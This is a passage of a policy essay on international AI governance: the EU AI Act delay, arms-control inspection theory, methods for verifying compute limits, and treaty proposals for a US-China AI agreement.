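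Critics of the delay also blamed lobbying. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cites an analysis by two campaign groups that found 69 percent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. These figures suggest that business had much more access than its critics, but they don't separate American companies from European ones and can't show whose requests mattered.

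Germany's influence is easier to see. Chancellor Friedrich Merz delayed the final negotiations by seeking an exemption for German industry, and the deal left machinery to separate rules. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps* attributes the machinery exemption to pressure from business, notably in Germany. The late standards can't explain the exemption, because missing standards are a reason to postpone a rule, not to exempt machinery from it.

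The Brussels Times and The Week also mention pressure from the Trump administration, which could have made European officials more willing to accept what their own companies wanted. But a threat can make a concession more likely and still probably not be the reason for it. As an invented example, suppose the late standards and European lobbying alone gave a 70 percent chance of a delay, and American pressure raised it to 85 percent. Europe would then postpone the rules in 85 of 100 such cases, but in 70 of those it would have done so anyway. American pressure would have been necessary in only 15 of the 85 delays, or about 18 percent.

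### A concession under another name

The Commission described the amendment as "simplification". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said when she presented the proposal that it was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Washington might welcome the change, but Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister who spoke for the member states, said the deal strengthened Europe's "digital sovereignty", meaning that Europe would depend less on foreigners.

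This probably made the change easier to pass. Lawmakers who would have refused to help Trump could vote to help European companies and to fix a deadline that nobody could meet. American criticism had also been too broad for anyone to match the new dates to a demand from Trump, which helped. Helmut Kohl had similarly kept up an appearance of independence over West Germany's missiles in 1987.

The presentation didn't convince everyone. Critics said Europe was caving in to Big Tech, according to Business Standard's *EU countries, lawmakers agree to dilute AI rules, delay implementation* (2026). By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act overregulates and that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time.

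The delay is a larger concession than it looks, because the high-risk rules don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin unless those systems are later changed significantly or public authorities use them. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Soares that a company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 might never have to comply. Officials could call the change a matter of timing even though some systems would escape the rules permanently.

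### Allies, rivals and dependence

Europe is an American ally, and governments accept criticism more readily from friendly states than from rivals, as Terman and Voeten found in human rights reviews. But those reviews carry no penalties, while Washington paired its criticism with tariff threats. Europe rejected Washington's demands on taxes but kept discussing AI safety with it in forums such as the G7, so the alliance may still have limited the damage. There is no clear sign that American pressure made the EU's AI rules stricter than they would otherwise have been.

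Dependence on other countries influenced both targets more than appeals did. The United States needs Chinese rare earths, and in 2025 it traded some of its technology controls while making no concessions on global AI rules. Europe relies on American chips, cloud services and military protection, so it had much to lose from a quarrel. But dependence also makes concessions look more like submission, which gives leaders another reason to refuse any they can't justify on domestic grounds.

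Beijing could use the European method too. If Washington wanted Chinese companies to test their models before release, it could ask privately and let Chinese regulators adopt the tests as part of their own safety framework. To the Chinese public, Beijing would appear to be improving its own rules. Beijing would find it much harder to present visits by American inspectors that way.

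## Asking for verification without provoking refusal

Beijing might refuse visits from American inspectors to protect secrets as well as to avoid embarrassment. Inspectors who come to count chips in its data centres may also learn how a company trains its models, or where a saboteur could do the most damage, and they would keep that knowledge if the agreement collapsed. A request for verification can therefore look like a request to spy, even if the government making it only wants to check that its rival is complying.

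### Why inspection makes arms control rare

States spend vast sums on weapons, although rivals could save money by agreeing to build fewer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such agreements are rare because the access needed to prove compliance may also help the other side win a war. They consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could prove it wasn't cheating by opening its territory to inspectors.

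In one model, inspection must catch violations reliably enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. But it mustn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 60 units by cheating unnoticed and loses 40 if caught. It no longer benefits from cheating once the chance of getting caught exceeds 60 percent. But better inspections also give the inspecting state more military information, worth 4 units for every 10 percentage points they add to that chance. If the inspecting state values the agreement at 30 units, it will honor the agreement only while the information is worth less than that, which means the chance of catching a cheater must stay below 75 percent. Any inspection scheme with a detection chance between 60 and 75 percent would therefore work. If each 10 points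 revealed information worth 6 units instead, the upper limit would drop to 50 percent, below the 60 percent needed to deter cheating, and no scheme would work.

Surprisingly, the two sides in the model could always make a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, however tempting it was to cheat.

Several past negotiations fit the argument. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and journalists could count in the shipyards, but not armies or aircraft. Checking those would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared they would discover how low Britain's stocks of war material were. The 1987 missile treaty avoided this problem at one Soviet factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

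In Iraq the problem ended in war. Saddam Hussein had suspended his banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspecting it would have shown his enemies how to reach him. In captured recordings, his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime, though some later investigators thought he was bluffing to deter Iran. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons. A public demand to inspect AI labs would invite the same mistake of treating a refusal as proof of guilt.

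Coe and Vaynman's explanation is persuasive, but the danger of inspection is partly a matter of opinion, and leaders who want a deal have a reason to play it down. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders decided that inspectors would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them. They wanted a treaty for political reasons, so their new view of inspection may have resulted from that wish as much as it led to the agreement.

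AI is a difficult case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. Inspection has to be more intrusive when the restricted activity resembles a civilian one, and the same chips can serve a hospital or a weapons designer. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that governments also don't want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses. Inspection is also riskier when a site holds other secrets, and a large data centre may contain customers' records, military work and models that cost billions to develop.

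### What inspectors would check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two questions: whether a country's declared computers did what the country says they did, and whether the country has any large collections of chips that it hasn't declared.

Verification naturally starts with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and only a few companies make them. Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what each data centre uses them for and how much computing went into each model. Research is harder to check. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that researchers made about half of the innovations behind two well-known models with very little computing power. Testing an idea at full scale takes far more computing power, so that stage is easier to notice.

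The table lists some of the main methods. It draws on these two papers and on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

| Method | What it checks | What it may reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | Where chips are | The size and layout of data centres | Usable now, if inspectors can get in |
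| Location signals from the chips | Where chips are | Perhaps only a rough location | Needs chips that resist tampering better |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether chips did the declared work | Models and data, unless the device keeps them confidential | Needs years of development |
| Power meters, plus repeating samples of the work | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Power use, and some code and data | Needs research and a computer centre that both sides trust |
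| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | That the chips can't join a large training run | Very little, since inspectors don't need the code | Needs small changes to existing equipment, and site visits |
| Tests run in a sealed-off part of a chip | How a model performs on agreed tests | Only the results, if the seal holds | Existing chips may not withstand a hostile state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects and banned research | Whatever the person knows | Usable now, but of uncertain reliability |
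| AI review of a lab's code | Banned research | Ideally, only violations | Needs an AI reviewer that both sides trust |

Power meters and repeated samples would help inspectors account for a data centre's computing without reading most of the code. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm that 6.9 million went on permitted work, only 300,000 remain, too few for a banned training run that needed 2 million.

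*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends test messages to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is doing.

The verification methods that are ready today tend to be the most offensive to the country under inspection. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with physical access often don't need technology that doesn't exist yet, but a suspicious government is least willing to grant that access. Whistleblower programmes don't need new technology either, but the strongest versions promise asylum to informants and their families, which Beijing would probably see as an invitation to defect.

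Better technology could ease this problem, but verification would get harder during the wait for it. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing, and by one estimate the amount needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if inspectors have to watch clusters as small as 9,000 chips today, they would have to watch clusters as small as 1,000 in two years. Smaller clusters are easier to hide, so inspectors would need more access to stay as confident as before.

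Governments could combine several verification methods. If three independent checks each miss a violation half the time, all three miss it only one time in eight. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Independence matters because a government that fooled one check with false records might otherwise fool the others the same way.

Even a perfect check that a company stayed below a computing limit wouldn't show that its model is safe. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that researchers have no comparable way to show in advance that an AI system will do harm. An agreement on chips or computing is therefore easier to verify than an agreement on safety.

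### Three proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction, has drafted a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Any run above a hundredth of that limit would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer would have to disclose all its training code and data. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility and register it.

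The United States and China would run the system through a council on which each had a veto. Both would have to agree before inspectors visited a suspicious site, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. The veto makes the treaty easier to sign but weakens the inspections that would matter most. Each country could still use its own intelligence agencies, and a blocked visit would arouse suspicion. But a government might block a visit to protect an unrelated secret, as Saddam Hussein did.

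A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still sabotage or even bomb its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These terms discourage countries from joining as well as from leaving. If a government sees a 20 percent chance that it will one day want to leave, and leaving would mean a loss of 200 units, it must subtract 40 from the value of joining. It would then reject a treaty otherwise worth 30.

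Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar limit on training but would make the agreement much easier to leave. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one.

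The short notice period makes joining less frightening, but a member that kept its chips could be training a banned model four months after giving notice, which makes the agreement less reassuring. Finke accepts this because a government that can't leave legally may cheat instead.

Elmgren and Koh ask for much less in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Before the September summit, they proposed a voluntary channel for civilian officials to share technical facts about malfunctions, stolen models and similar emergencies. It would give neither country an advantage and wouldn't be used to assign blame. The two governments have since agreed on a channel with the same general purpose, but they haven't published its rules.

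| | Draft treaty (2025) | Five-year limit (2026) | Incident channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first? | Nobody: all register their chips within 120 days | Nobody: all accept the limit together | Whichever government has an incident to report |
| Are duties equal? | Yes between the US and China, but other members have no veto | Yes, the same limit for everyone | Yes, and they are voluntary |
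| What happens if a party leaves? | It gives 12 months' notice and gives up its large chip clusters | It gives four months' notice and keeps its chips | The other country loses a source of warnings |

A country might also abandon the incident channel without saying so. Elmgren and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided in 2001. They suggest regular exchanges between emergencies, so that officials get used to the channel and quickly notice if the other side stops answering. They also warn that China may want concessions for taking part. Neither government can demand much if both think they need the channel.

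### An illustration: when the target refuses

Suppose an AI agreement is worth 30 units to Beijing because it would also restrain American companies. The inspections would expose secrets worth 20, and giving in to a public American demand would lose the leadership 15 at home. This calculation is like the earlier acceptance rule, except that Beijing weighs a benefit instead of a threatened penalty.

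| How Washington asks | Value of the deal | Secrets exposed | Loss from yielding publicly | Beijing's net gain | Beijing's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly, for the original inspections | 30 | 20 | 15 | −5 | No |
| Publicly, for a less revealing method | 30 | 10 | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| Privately, for the original inspections | 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Privately, for a less revealing method | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 | Yes |

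In this example, Washington can get an agreement either by making inspections less revealing or by changing the way it asks. Less revealing inspections help only if they still catch enough violations, which in the earlier example meant more than 60 percent. If a method exposed half as much but caught only 50 percent, Beijing would sign, but the inspections would not deter cheating.

A private request may not stay secret for long once American inspectors arrive. With the original inspections, Beijing still gains if the resulting political damage stays below 10. A joint announcement might keep the damage that low if people saw the deal as an agreement between equals, but probably not if they remembered an American ultimatum.

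*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would each prefer to stop developing superintelligence. If both are afraid enough of losing control of it, each stops regardless of what the other does, and neither needs inspectors. If that fear is somewhat weaker, both would like to stop together but are afraid that the other will carry on in secret. Verification is most useful in this second case, because it addresses the fear of secret development.

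If a state would rather race even when its rival has stopped, an agreement needs both verification and a penalty that the state expects to face if inspectors catch it. In the model, a country that is behind may have this preference because it hopes to overtake while the leader is being careful, and asking for verification more tactfully wouldn't change that.

### How to make the request

Governments should sound each other out privately before they announce terms. Officials can ask which sites the other government considers off limits and design inspections that avoid them, which is hard to do once a president has promised voters access to everything. Private talks can also cause misunderstandings. In the test ban talks, the two governments came away with different ideas of how many inspections they had discussed, so negotiators should exchange numbers in writing. Nor will private talks help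 a government that intends to misuse what its inspectors find. Washington, for example, could hardly have reassured Saddam while it was helping people plot against him.

Reciprocal wording should reduce the embarrassment of agreeing, because neither government would be submitting to the other. An analysis on the security website War on the Rocks recommends preserving parity and symmetry in arms control. Washington could also borrow Beijing's language. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a July speech in which Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. Chinese officials would find a proposal that used that phrase harder to denounce as foreign. But MIRI chose the statements in its report because they were encouraging, and none includes an offer to admit foreign inspectors.

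Reciprocity also doesn't remove the danger of inspection. Coe and Vaynman extended their model to let both states arm and be monitored, and their main results still held. Identical rules can also affect the two sides unequally. Inspectors might learn more in China, where the government keeps more of its affairs secret, but American labs have more advanced models to lose. If mutual inspection exposed American secrets worth 25 and Washington valued the agreement at 20, Washington would have to reject the terms it had proposed.

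Technical groups can look for verification methods that reveal less before politicians commit to anything. For example, engineers from both countries could try to break the same monitoring device without installing it in a working data centre. Both governments would learn whether it worked without conceding anything.

These groups will need officials who can act on what they find. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the main reason the 2024 Geneva talks did not outlast the change of American president was that generalist diplomats ran them. That may overstate the importance of staffing, since a new administration can drop talks whoever attends them. Technical agencies, meanwhile, can lack authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, can't decide whether a company may release one. The White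 House removed the center's new director after four days in April 2026, so Chinese officials might reasonably wonder how long the center's promises would last.

The choice of subject also affects how much each side must reveal. Asia Society suggests starting with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because neither government wants terrorists to get such weapons. American nuclear officials have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, so they have methods to discuss. Cyberattacks would be more awkward to discuss, since each country suspects the other of carrying them out.

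Small first steps let each government see how the other behaves before it risks anything valuable. Scher and colleagues sketch a route to their treaty that begins with a joint promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The two governments would then confidentially disclose their most consequential AI systems each year and warn each other before large training runs. Limits and inspections would come later. But a government might share accident reports for years and still refuse inspectors, so success with the early steps is weak evidence that the later ones will work. Progress could also be too slow. Asia Society expects the basic arrangements alone to take at least a year or two to build, and AI will have changed a good deal by then.

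The order in which countries join also matters. Belfield proposes building an international agency out of cooperation among America's allies and attracting other countries by offering them advanced chips. Starting with allies would give inspectors practice in friendly countries. But it would also present China with rules that others had written, and Cai Cuihong has said China won't accept such rules. Chips are also a weaker incentive than they seemed in 2024, because Beijing is now rejecting many of the chips it can buy.

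A leader can also offer restraint publicly before asking for any, as Kennedy did over nuclear tests in 1963. Washington could publish a register of its largest chip clusters, or invite neutral inspectors into one American data centre to try out an inspection method. Beijing could respond to such an offer without looking obedient. The offer would also be more convincing than a speech, because Beijing could see the inspections happen. Beijing might take the information and offer nothing back, but Washington could limit its loss by opening one site for six months and extending the trial only if China opened a similar one.

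### Who has to know

Private diplomacy can become a way to avoid scrutiny, and an AI agreement could not work if it stayed secret. Scientists could not follow a research ban they didn't know about, and whistleblowers could not report violations of it. The two governments would also need help from countries that make chips. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, so inspectors tracking new chips would have to tell Taiwanese companies what they were doing.

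Legislators would also have to trust the result. The US Senate must approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds vote, and Congress can impose sanctions that wreck an informal bargain. Senators who learned from a newspaper that American labs were being inspected would probably assume the president had given away too much. Allies might suspect that Washington had traded their interests for a quiet deal with Beijing. A few officials who had seen the evidence couldn't settle these doubts just by saying that China was complying.

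Private promises are also easier to break. Finke assumes that no country could switch off another's chips, in which case a government's main reason to comply would be the damage to its reputation if it cheated. Suppose a government would gain 20 units by breaking its promise. If the promise is public, it would lose 30 units in reputation, so it keeps its word. If only one rival knows, it might lose just 10, so it would gain by cheating. The rival could publish its evidence, but the government could deny making the promise.

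Governments can avoid most of these problems by negotiating in private and publishing what they agree, while keeping some technical details confidential. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons was public, but the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their weapons under a classified agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, publishes regular reports but protects the industrial secrets its inspectors learn. Under an AI agreement, governments could likewise publish the limits, the number of inspections and whether each country had passed, but keep the layout of the data centres confidential.
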